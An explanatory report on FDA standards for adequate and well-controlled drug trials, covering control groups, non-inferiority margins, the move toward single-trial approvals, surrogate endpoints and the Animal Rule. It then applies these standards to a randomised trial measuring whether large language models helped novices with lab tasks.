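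The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), non-binding guidance from an international effort to harmonise drug rules, describes less obvious ways in which knowing which treatment patients receive can distort a trial. Staff may try harder to follow up the patients in one group, or give some patients additional medicines. They may leave a patient's results out of the analysis, or choose a different statistical method. Blinding can also fail during a trial if a drug has side effects that patients and doctors recognise. Having someone else rate the patients, without knowing their treatment, partly reduces the resulting bias.

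The methods of assessment have to be well defined because otherwise nobody can say what the 60 per cent who responded have in common. One interviewer might call a patient "improved" for sleeping better and another only for going back to work. The company should therefore explain what it measured, how it made the observations and what counted as a response. If the method is unreliable, so that the same patient gets a different score on a different day, the random variation can hide a real effect.

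The last characteristic is an adequate analysis of the results. Suppose the tablet is useless and 90 of the 200 patients in each group respond. In the tablet group, 50 of the patients who did not respond had stopped treatment because of side effects. If the company leaves those 50 out, it can report a response rate of 60 per cent (90 of 150) for the tablet, against 45 per cent for the placebo. FDA reviewers knew this problem well from antibiotics, where the result depends largely on which patients the company includes, and leaving a patient out often involves a close judgment that does not appear in a table. They therefore expected to need individual patients' case reports more often for antibiotics than for blood-pressure drugs, where few patients drop out and a table of readings is usually enough.

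### Five kinds of control

The regulation now recognises five kinds of control, one more than in 1970.

| Control | What the comparison group receives | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | An inactive preparation that resembles the drug | The regulation sets no special condition |
| Dose comparison | Another dose of the same drug | The regulation sets no special condition |
| No treatment | Nothing in place of the drug | Objective measurements are available and the placebo effect is negligible |
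| Active treatment | A drug already known to work | For example, when going without treatment would be against the patient's interest |
| Historical | No treatment or an older treatment, given to comparable patients in the past | Special circumstances, such as a disease with high and predictable mortality or a drug with a self-evident effect |

Some companies feared that the FDA was ranking the types of control because its list began with the placebo. The FDA answered that the order roughly reflects how easy the results are to interpret. It said companies should choose a control for ethical, scientific and practical reasons, and that it had approved products based on studies using each type on the list.

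A placebo-controlled trial is easy to interpret because, with randomisation and blinding, the groups differ only in whether they receive the drug's active ingredient. But a company usually cannot ethically give patients a placebo if an existing treatment would prevent death or permanent harm. The FDA guidance describes several ways to use a placebo without leaving patients in danger. In an add-on trial, everyone receives the standard treatment plus either the new drug or a placebo. With early escape, a patient who gets worse moves promptly to another treatment, and needing to switch counts as a trial outcome. In a randomised withdrawal trial, everyone takes the drug at first and is then randomly assigned to continue it or switch to a placebo. If the patients who switched relapse more often, the drug was probably helping them.

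A comparison of doses can show that a drug works if patients on the higher dose do better. If both doses do equally well, the trial may show very little, because both doses may have worked or neither may have. In a comparison with no treatment, patients know whether they are taking something, so this control suits results such as survival better than results such as mood.

Historical controls are the riskiest. They can be enough when a drug's effect is obvious, as when a general anaesthetic puts people to sleep. For most drugs, though, patients from old records tend to do worse than the control patients in a randomised trial, even when the researchers have tried to choose similar people. The FDA guidance suggests this is because trials have stricter entry criteria and admit patients who are less sick than those in the records. So a company can end up with the lopsided comparison between the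 two clinics without being dishonest. The guidance therefore calls for much larger differences and much more extreme levels of statistical significance than in a randomised trial, and warns that significance tests are less reliable with historical controls. It also treats a comparison of patients before and after treatment as externally controlled at best, because the researchers still have to guess what would have happened without the drug.

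### When two drugs look alike

Suppose the company compares its tablet with an established antidepressant instead of a placebo, and 52 per cent of patients respond to each. The new tablet may be as good as the old one, or 52 per cent might have responded to a placebo too, in which case neither drug had any effect in this trial.

A company that wants to use a finding that its new drug and an older drug perform similarly must assess whether its study could have detected a difference between them. It must also give reasons to believe that both drugs worked in the study, for example by citing earlier trials in which the older drug beat a placebo. The FDA added the requirement for an explanation in 1985, reasoning that this kind of trial indirectly compares the new drug with a placebo through the older drug.

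The FDA guidance uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial that finds a difference has demonstrated this ability. If it finds no difference, the reader needs some other reason to think that it could have found one. This applies to placebo trials too, because when a drug fails to beat a placebo, the drug may be ineffective or the trial may have been unable to detect its effect.

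Many good trials have shown that the standard drugs for conditions such as depression, anxiety, angina and seasonal allergies are effective, but in other well-controlled trials the same drugs fail to beat a placebo. This happens because placebo patients often improve a lot and vary widely, or because the drug's effect is small. A company testing a new antidepressant against an old one therefore cannot assume that the old one was working in its particular trial, so matching it is not enough to prove that the new drug works.

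The argument is easier for many infections, because antibiotics cure far more patients than would recover in the same time without them. Suppose earlier trials show that an old antibiotic reliably cures at least 20 percentage points more patients than a placebo. A new antibiotic that cures 20 points fewer than the old one might be no better than a placebo. So the company must rule out a shortfall of that size, and it would normally set a stricter limit, say 10 points, to ensure the new drug keeps a good part of the benefit. The company must choose this limit, called the non-inferiority margin, before the trial.

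Suppose the new antibiotic cures 78 per cent of patients and the old one 80 per cent. With 100 patients in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 13 points worse to 9 points better. That range includes a shortfall of 10 points, so the trial fails. With 400 patients in each group, the interval narrows to about 8 points worse to 4 points better, and the trial succeeds. The cure rates are the same in both trials, but only the larger one has enough patients to rule out a shortfall of 10 points.

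A large trial is still not enough if the company runs it badly. In a placebo trial, carelessness usually hurts the company because it hides the difference the company hopes to find. But carelessness can help a company that is trying to show that its drug is no worse than an old one. The two groups may look alike because patients forgot their tablets, never had the disease, or recovered so easily that no drug could help them further. Blinding doesn't fully solve the problem, because raters who know that every patient is on an active drug may count borderline cases as successes in both groups. Some errors still hurt the company, such as imprecise measurement, which widens the confidence interval, but on the whole the company has less reason to be careful than in a placebo trial.

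One solution is to add a placebo group to the trial. If the old drug beats the placebo, the trial had assay sensitivity, meaning it could detect an effective drug, and readers can trust what it shows about the new one. Otherwise, the trial lacked assay sensitivity, and a poor result for the new drug proves little.

The same logic applies to safety. A company trying to show that its drug does not cause some side effect may find equally few cases among patients on the drug and on a placebo. According to the FDA guidance, such a study should ordinarily include another drug that does cause the side effect, to show that the study could have detected it. Similarly, a test that finds no dangerous ability in an AI model may have been unable to detect one.

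### How much of the rule is fixed

Much of the regulation's wording is cautious. Researchers "ordinarily" assign patients at random in a trial whose control group is treated at the same time. Blinding appears after "such as", as an example of a measure against bias. Placebo trials "usually" include both randomisation and blinding. Some criteria depend on words such as "adequate", which the Supreme Court in Hynson's case thought too vague to apply on the face of a study.

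In 1985 some commenters objected to calling the seven characteristics "essentials", because a study could lack one and still be sound. One suggested putting the list in a guideline, so that researchers could depart from it without asking permission. The FDA kept the list in the regulation but said that it applied the list "with judgment, not as a check-list" and did not reject a basically sound study for minor technical faults. It also explained that many of the items are meant to obtain a description that scientists can assess, and do not themselves reduce bias.

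The FDA is stricter when deciding whether to grant a company a hearing about a drug's effectiveness than when reviewing a study. Its hearing rule generally requires the company to rely on studies "meeting all of the precise requirements" of the section. This difference makes sense, but it means a company cannot count on leniency once the FDA has turned its drug down.

Paragraph (c) keeps the 1970 waiver. A company can request one before or after the study, and must explain why a criterion is "not reasonably applicable" and why the result is still substantial evidence. One commenter in 1985 asked the FDA to loosen the test and excuse a criterion "in view of other factors". The FDA refused because the statute requires adequate and well-controlled studies and the agency wanted to keep exceptions narrow.

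As worded, the waiver covers only the seven characteristics in paragraph (b), so the company must still standardise the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity and dosage form under paragraph (d). If some patients in the depression trial had received tablets twice as strong as the rest, nobody could tell which strength had produced the 60 per cent response rate. Standardisation also matters after the trial, because changing how a company makes a drug's active substance can alter its particle size or crystal form, and so how much of it reaches the patient's bloodstream. The FDA therefore requires companies to get approval before they change the method of synthesis, so that its conclusions about the drug it reviewed still apply to the drug on sale.

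The waiver also does not cover paragraph (e), which rules out approval based only on uncontrolled or partially controlled studies. Such studies can provide valuable information about safety, since a doctor does not always need a control group to notice that a drug may be harming people. But they count for so little as evidence of effectiveness that in 1985 the FDA did not require companies to tabulate each patient's effectiveness data from the uncontrolled studies in the later stages of testing. Paragraph (e) also excludes isolated case reports and "random experience" altogether, so neither the grateful letters about Banbar nor Upjohn's 750 million doses would count as evidence.

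So the company must make some comparison and must know what drug it is testing. Nearly every other requirement in the regulation is open to argument, but the company has to make the argument. A study that meets the standard may also stop being accepted later. In 1985, one commenter asked the FDA to promise never to withdraw a drug because the agency's standards for an adequate study had changed. The FDA declined, saying that it had to judge drugs by current scientific standards.

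The regulation also determines whether a study qualifies, but provides no measure of how much a qualifying study proves. Trials with 40 patients and with 4,000 can both have all seven characteristics. In a revised draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA treats a trial's design, conduct, analysis plan and results as factors in the strength of its evidence, and says that approval will depend on that strength.

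## How much evidence is enough, and when does the FDA bend the standard?

The 1962 law requires "investigations" without saying how many, and for decades the FDA took the plural to mean at least two. In draft guidance from 2019, the FDA described its usual reading as two adequate and well-controlled studies, "each convincing on its own". The agency made exceptions, such as for a single large trial run at many hospitals, but a company with a new drug generally expected to pay for two trials.

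The word "investigations" is weak evidence that Congress meant to require more than one trial, since it may have used the plural only because drug companies run many trials. A better argument for requiring more than one is that a single good result may be due to luck or to something peculiar to that trial, and a second trial is a way to find out.

### What a second trial adds

Companies commonly test a drug at a one-sided significance level of 0.025, so a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial. If it has to pass two independent trials, the chance falls to 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

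A regulator also wants to know how likely a drug that passes is to work, which depends on what share of the drugs entering trials work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial has 90 per cent power, meaning that it detects an effective drug 90 per cent of the time. After one trial, 90 effective drugs have passed, along with 22 or 23 of the 900 useless ones, so about 80 per cent of the drugs that passed work. After two trials, 81 effective drugs are left and, on average, about half a useless one, so about 99 per cent of the drugs that passed both work.

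Requiring a second trial adds expense and also rejects more effective drugs. Under the two-trial rule, 19 of the 100 effective drugs fail, compared with 10 under a one-trial rule.

The same calculation gives very different answers for long shots and for safe bets:

| Share of tested drugs that work | Chance that a drug works after one positive trial | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 42% | 96% |
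| 1 in 10 | 80% | 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 99.9% |

So a second trial matters most when there was little reason to expect the drug to work. If several similar drugs have already helped patients with the same disease, the new one may belong in the bottom row, where a single positive trial is fairly convincing. Confirmatory evidence plays roughly this role. It supports the first trial's result but doesn't come from a second full trial.

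The FDA could also get the same protection against chance from one larger trial by requiring a one-sided significance level of 0.000625. The depression tablet described earlier, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.0013, would pass at the ordinary level but fail at this one. A single trial with as many patients as two ordinary trials combined would detect an effective drug about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for two separate trials. If chance were the only concern, companies should therefore run one large trial instead of two.

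The case for two trials therefore rests on errors other than chance. Suppose that for 5 per cent of useless drugs, a side effect lets the interviewers work out who is taking the drug, and the interviewers' hopes are enough to make the drug pass. If both trials have this flaw, 45 useless drugs pass both, and only about 64 per cent of drugs with two positive trials work. A positive result from a single trial without the flaw would be more reliable.

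In its June 2026 draft, the FDA warns that identical trials can share the same bias and says that two trials of different design may be more persuasive. For example, a company with a new diabetes drug could run one trial in patients who rely on diet and exercise and another in patients who already take two or three other drugs.

The figure of 1 in 1,600 also holds only if the company ran just two trials. If it ran five trials of a useless drug, at least two would come out positive about 1 time in 170, and the company could then present only those two. The FDA says that it will weigh all the relevant trials, and that a sound trial showing no effect can cast doubt on the positive ones unless the company has a compelling explanation for the difference.

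### How one trial became the first option

In 1997 Congress amended the definition of substantial evidence to allow the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial and confirmatory evidence if it decides, "based on relevant science", that they are enough. The confirmatory evidence can come from before or after the trial.

The amendment mostly wrote into law what the FDA was already doing. The agency had issued draft guidance on relying on a single trial some months earlier, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). Arnall Golden Gregory's *A Guide to FDA’s Evolving Interpretation* describes Congress as having confirmed the FDA's interpretation.

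The final version, FDA's *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998), gave examples of when other evidence could support a single trial. In limited circumstances, it also let a company rely on one large trial, run at many hospitals, with a very strong result on an outcome such as survival. The 2019 draft added advice on rare diseases and on diseases without an effective treatment.

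FDA's later draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness With One Adequate and Well-Controlled Clinical Investigation* (2023), concentrated on the confirmatory evidence. This could include evidence of the drug's biological mechanism, animal data, results for related drugs, and records of what happens to untreated patients. Endpoints News' *FDA offers more guidance on relying on just one trial* reported that the amount a company needed would depend on the single trial.

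In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and the head of its biologics centre, Vinay Prasad, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. A journal article is an unusual place to announce a change this large, and both men left the agency soon afterwards. The acting commissioner later wrote that the FDA lists its policies in its guidance database. According to Mondaq, he added that an earlier article by the two men had not stated FDA policy.

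The revised draft guidance of June 2026 puts the single-trial route first and describes two ways to use it. A company can pair one trial with strong confirmatory evidence, generally from adequate and well-controlled trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or of related drugs. If the company lacks such evidence, the single trial must be "highly persuasive", and early, smaller studies may then be enough to confirm it.

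Lawyers disagree about whether this makes one trial the default. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes it as the new default and suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. Commentary on Mondaq points out that the agency doesn't explicitly endorse a default. Both readings have some basis in the text, because the FDA lists reasons its reviewers may still recommend a second trial, including a first trial with too narrow a range of patients. But a company is in a better position if it opens negotiations with one trial as the normal plan than if it has to ask for an exception.

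The new draft is stricter in one respect. A company with a single trial, however large, must now also submit some confirmatory evidence. The FDA removed its 2019 discussion of when one trial could be the legal and scientific equivalent of two, saying that this discussion may have caused confusion.

The document is not binding. The FDA still listed it as a draft on 26 August 2026 and took comments until 22 September. Even the final version will contain only recommendations.

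### What the FDA wants from the trial

With fewer trials to compare, the FDA has to examine each one more closely. In the 2026 draft, the FDA says that better results than a randomised control group generally provide strong evidence. It still accepts comparisons with patients outside the trial in some circumstances, but warns that these comparisons are prone to bias.

A well-designed trial can still fail to meet the standard if the company runs it badly. The FDA gives two examples of randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials that may not count as adequate and well-controlled. In one, so many patients drop out that their missing results could have changed the trial's conclusion. In the other, the drug's effects reveal who is taking it, and knowing this can influence the main result, such as how far patients walk in six minutes.

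The draft asks for more than the regulation does on how a company analyzes its results. The regulation lets the company explain its methods afterwards, while the draft says it should specify its main analysis in advance, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. The draft also says the company should plan checks on its assumptions. For example, if 20 patients disappeared from the drug group, the company could check whether the drug would still look effective if most of them had got worse.

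A positive result has to matter to patients. A very large trial can detect an effect too small for anyone to notice, though a small effect may be worth having if the drug prevents deaths. For a trial to count as highly persuasive, the FDA also expects support from other prespecified measures and from the main groups of patients, such as older and younger ones.

The draft treats the 0.025 significance level as common practice rather than a fixed rule. The FDA may want a stricter level if there was little earlier evidence that the drug would work (the top row of the table). It may accept a looser one for serious or rare diseases, where rejecting an effective drug does more harm and a company may not find enough patients for a large trial. At a level of 0.05, a positive result is right about 95 per cent of the time if half of the drugs tested for the disease work, but only about two-thirds of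 the time if one in ten does. A company has to agree on the level with the FDA beforehand, since otherwise it could choose whichever level its result met.

Running fewer trials also means testing the drug on fewer patients, which makes side effects harder to discover. A side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing among 1,000 treated patients, and a 61 per cent chance among 500. The FDA therefore warns that a trial may be large enough to show that a drug works but too small or too short to show that it is safe.

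### Measuring something else: aducanumab

The FDA can also bend the standard by accepting a surrogate endpoint in place of a clinical endpoint. A clinical endpoint measures what patients care about, which is how they feel, how they function or whether they survive. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as a blood test or a scan, that is supposed to predict the clinical endpoint. Trials that use surrogate endpoints often finish sooner and need fewer patients.

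An indirect measure of benefit can also be misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats are a sign of danger. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported the deaths in a trial of two of these drugs. All the patients had already responded to the drugs with fewer irregular heartbeats, but 63 of the 755 who went on taking one of them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

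The FDA gives ordinary approval based on surrogates that studies have validated, such as blood pressure. Since 1992 it has also given accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then usually run another trial to show that patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if they don't.

The best-known dispute over this route concerned aducanumab, Biogen's antibody against Alzheimer's disease. It removes amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that many researchers believe help cause the disease. Biogen ran two trials of the same design with about 1,640 patients each. In March 2019 it stopped both for futility, because an interim analysis predicted that neither would succeed.

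Seven months later Biogen announced that data collected after the cut-off for that analysis had changed the results. *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein et al., 2022) reports that in one trial, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less over 78 weeks than those on placebo, on an 18-point dementia scale. That is a 22 per cent smaller decline (p = 0.012). In the other trial, patients on the high dose declined 0.03 points more than those on placebo. Biogen said the results differed because more patients in the first trial had received the full high dose for long enough.

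That may be true, but Biogen came up with the explanation after seeing the results, and the ordinary way to test it would have been a third trial. In November 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes.

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, on different grounds. The drug had clearly reduced the plaques, and the agency judged that this was reasonably likely to help patients. Three of the advisers resigned. Medicare, the public insurer of most Americans with Alzheimer's, restricted payment largely to patients in trials, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug. Biogen also ended the trial that was supposed to establish whether aducanumab slows the disease, so nobody knows whether it does.

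Evidence for the plaque theory has grown somewhat stronger since then. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck et al., 2023) reported that another antibody against amyloid reduced patients' decline by 0.45 points on the same scale, in a trial with 1,795 patients. This makes the FDA's guess about the surrogate look more reasonable than it did in 2021. But the trial tested only lecanemab, and results have varied widely among antibodies against amyloid.

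In a footnote to the 2026 draft, the FDA says that accelerated approval still requires substantial evidence of effectiveness. There is some logic to this even after aducanumab, because controlled trials did show that the drug removed plaques. The evidence that removing plaques helps patients was weaker, and a trial that measures only plaques can't strengthen it, however well run. In late 2022 Congress responded to the wider problem of late or missing follow-up trials by letting the FDA require that such a trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

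### Animals in place of patients

Companies cannot test some drugs in patients. A company developing a smallpox treatment has no patients to enroll, because the disease no longer exists in nature, and it cannot ethically infect volunteers. The FDA's Animal Rule, adopted in 2002, lets a company show effectiveness in animals when human trials would be unethical or unfeasible. The rule covers drugs against serious or life-threatening harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear substances.

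The rule has four main conditions:

- Researchers understand reasonably well how the substance does its harm and how the drug prevents it.
- The drug works in more than one animal species, or in one whose response is known to predict the human response well.
- The study measures something clearly related to the benefit people would want, usually survival.
- The data allow the company to choose an effective dose for humans.

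The animal studies must be adequate and well-controlled, and the company still has to test the drug's safety in people. If an outbreak or attack ever makes it possible, the company also has to study how well the drug works in patients.

In 2018 the FDA approved tecovirimat for smallpox under this rule. The drug had protected monkeys and rabbits from related viruses, and healthy volunteers had taken it to test its safety. Researchers later tested it in people with mpox, a related disease, which gave a partial check on the animal results. In 2024 the US National Institutes of Health announced that the drug had not healed patients' sores faster than a placebo in a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It might still save lives in smallpox, which is much deadlier, but the result is a reason to be careful about inferring from animal studies, even good ones, that a drug will work in people.

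Tests of whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon have a similar problem. Testers can't ethically let people build the weapon, so they have to measure a proxy.

### What the FDA has accepted in practice

*Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents, 2005–2012* (Downing et al., 2014) examined the 448 main trials behind the approval of 188 new drugs for 206 uses. About 37 per cent of the uses rested on a single main trial, and for 45 per cent the main trials had measured only surrogate outcomes. Yet 89 per cent of the trials were randomised and 80 per cent were double-blind.

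Zhang and colleagues found that the share of approvals with at least two main trials fell from about 81 per cent in 1995–1997 to about 53 per cent in 2015–2017 (*Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents, 1995–2017*, 2020).

By 2024, 66 per cent of the new drugs approved by the FDA's main drug centre relied on one trial, according to figures from the research firm AgencyIQ cited in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. The three counts may use slightly different definitions, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but two trials had clearly stopped being the norm well before Makary and Prasad announced the one-trial policy. Kristen Hege, a former executive at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, told BioSpace that she had not run two trials for an approval since the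 1990s, though she worked on cancer drugs, where relying on one trial has long been usual.

A fall in the number of trials doesn't prove that the FDA has become careless, because companies now develop more drugs for cancer and rare diseases, where a second trial may be unethical or have too few patients. Results after approval are better evidence of whether it has. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, follow-up trials had shown that 20 of these uses, or 43 per cent, helped patients live longer or better. The FDA had converted 29 to ordinary approval, so it converted some on the basis of another surrogate measure.

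### Too slow or too lenient?

Some critics say the standard is too strict, and others say it is too lax. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that it keeps useful drugs from patients. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation: The 1962 Drug Amendments* (1973), he found that companies introduced about 42 new chemical entities a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterward. He blamed the law for nearly all of the fall, and calculated that patients lost far more in good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones.

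Part of his argument was that there had been few useless drugs to keep out. If doctors had been buying many of them, he reasoned, they would have learned from experience and stopped, and sales of new drugs before 1962 showed little sign of this. This reasoning relies on the kind of evidence the judges had rejected in the Panalba case, since doctors learn little from experience with a useless drug if most of their patients recover anyway.

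McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) disputed his estimates in the same journal. Others pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and FDA officials argued that the number of important ones had hardly changed. Britain is a useful comparison because it did not require proof of effectiveness in the 1960s. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during that decade and about threefold in Britain. So something other than the new law was making drugs harder to discover, but the law is a likely reason the decline was steeper in the United States.

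Peltzman probably overstated the harm the rules do and understated their benefit, but the harm is real. It is easy to overlook because nobody counts a patient who dies while a good drug is still in trials as a victim of the rules.

Makary and Prasad made a similar case for the one-trial default. According to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*, they estimated that a single main trial costs $30 million to $150 million, and argued that running many trials offers no protection if the control group, endpoint or statistical plan is poor. Deva Puranam, a former executive at the drug company Viatris, replied that relying on one trial allows "outlier results to be mistaken for genuine breakthroughs".

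Makary and Prasad are right that two trials with the same flaw are worth little. But Puranam is right to worry about dropping the second trial when the trials are sound and the drug seemed unlikely to work beforehand, because the chance that such a drug works is 96 per cent after two successful trials and only 42 per cent after one. The safety of the new approach therefore depends on whether the FDA insists on stronger trials and better confirmatory evidence for unpromising drugs, which the draft allows but doesn't require.

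The FDA has accepted one trial instead of two, effects on plaques instead of on memory, studies in monkeys instead of in people, and looser significance levels, but it has hardly changed its list of the characteristics of an adequate and well-controlled study. The main exception to the need for a new controlled trial is for a new dose, form or group of patients, when such trials have already shown that the drug works.

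Companies and the FDA still argue about whether a particular study qualifies. In the same month as the one-trial announcement, the agency refused to review a flu vaccine from Moderna because the vaccine given to the control group was not the best available. It reversed that decision a week later, after Moderna agreed to do a further study in older adults. Both sides knew that this dispute was about the control group, but companies have much less guidance on how much evidence is enough. The FDA advises them to discuss that question with the agency before the trial starts.

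## Which of the drug criteria can a test of an AI model meet?

Most of the drug criteria apply to an uplift trial with little change, because its subjects are people. Researchers can select them by a written rule, assign them to groups at random, and compare those who have an AI model with those who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did all of this in a trial of large language models (LLMs), the type of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

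### 153 novices in a laboratory

The 153 participants were adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus. They told participants what to produce but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

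An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. All participants took a four-hour course on using LLMs before being assigned to a group, so the groups did not differ in training.

The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 later reported occasional use of AI anyway, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues point out that it is hard to keep such a control group from being exposed to AI, because participants can use commercial chatbots at home or share what they learn, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't buy the experimental drug themselves.

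Before the participants started, the researchers publicly registered their main outcome, which required a participant to complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling two pieces of DNA called plasmids, and producing the virus. They added the detailed statistical plan during the study, before the analysts knew who was in which group. The plan replaced the significance test they had first registered with one that works better when there are few successes.

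After the last session, the researchers also cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original target, because they had given participants too little plasmid to reach it. Changing the threshold that late would normally be a serious fault, but the researchers still did not know who had used an LLM, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

In the LLM group, 4 of 77 participants (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The one-sided p-value was 0.759, so the main result gives no evidence that LLMs helped.

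The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent of the LLM group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and the p-value was 0.025. But the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, so this result is weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.025 would normally be.

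Because so few people had completed the core tasks, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that LLM users are about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals include 1, the value for no effect. The researchers labelled this analysis post hoc, meaning they had not planned it in advance, and an FDA reviewer would probably treat it as a reason to run another trial.

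### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the comparison between the groups is imprecise. The success rate with LLMs was 1.4 percentage points lower. The usual formula for the standard error of a difference gives

√(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points, and so a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 9 points worse to 6 points better. This formula is only rough when successes are so rare. Hong and colleagues used a method that copes better with small counts, and their interval runs from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better.

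The trial's planners expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the LLM group to succeed, a gap of 21.6 points and a ratio of 2.15. The results rule out a gap that large, but the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are still consistent with LLMs doubling a novice's chance of success.

A company could therefore truthfully announce that the trial had ruled out the effect it was designed to detect, even though the trial had not ruled out a doubling of the success rate. A rule for such trials has to specify whether the difference in percentage points or the ratio counts. The ratio is probably the better guide to danger. Making a virus outside a stocked laboratory is harder than these tasks, so the baseline success rate there is likely to be lower, and a difference in percentage points would not carry over.

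To detect a doubling from 6.6 per cent with their planned 90 per cent power, the researchers would have needed about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had. The shortfall is understandable, because they ran pilots, and experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey also expected far more novices to succeed than did.

Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran volunteers through a draft protocol and concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They would rather describe in detail how an AI system changes what people do.

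Such descriptions can be informative. In the Cambridge trial, for example, the LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Its members also requested DNA materials sooner than the internet group did, but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave them wrong sequences.

But Romero-Severson and colleagues argue from the premise that nobody currently uses these studies for a "go/no-go" decision. A company that has promised extra safeguards once its model passes a threshold does have to make such a decision, and so would a regulator. A description of how people used the model would help them understand the result, but they would still need an estimate of how much the model helped, along with its uncertainty.

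### Blinding everyone but the participants

Participants can see whether they have a chatbot, so Hong and colleagues could not blind them. They also could not blind the two coordinators who collected the participants' samples, but they blinded everyone else who handled the results. Participants used pseudonyms, and the coordinators mixed samples from both groups before anyone assessed them. Instruments did most of the measuring, by counting living cells or reading a DNA sequence.

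The FDA accepts an untreated control group when objective measurements are available and the placebo effect is negligible. The trial has objective measurements, but its placebo effect may not be negligible, since participants who know that others have an AI assistant may give up sooner. Between the second and the last week, members of the internet group became more convinced that an LLM would have helped them, while LLM users became less convinced that it had. Still, the two groups lost almost the same number of members (12 and 13), and the internet group should have lost more if discouragement had driven people away.

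Researchers could get closer to a double-blind trial by giving the control group an older or weaker chatbot and not telling anyone which chatbot they had. Participants might still recognise a weak chatbot by its mistakes, much as patients recognise a drug by its side effects. This design would also change the question to how much more the new model helps than the old one. That may become the more useful question as chatbots become part of ordinary internet use.

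Drug trials are the model for much of this work. Hong and colleagues followed CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials in medicine, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites it too.

### Last year's models

A drug is still the same molecule when its trial is published, whereas an AI model may have a newer version by the time its test is published. The participants in Cambridge started work on 26 June 2025 with models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost eight months later, when Anthropic had already published a safety report on Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that the newest models could do.

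The treatment also changed during the trial. The researchers added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. Participants could switch between three companies' models whenever they liked, and some barely used them. The equivalent in a drug trial would be letting patients choose their own drug and dose, and offering them a new drug in the final week.

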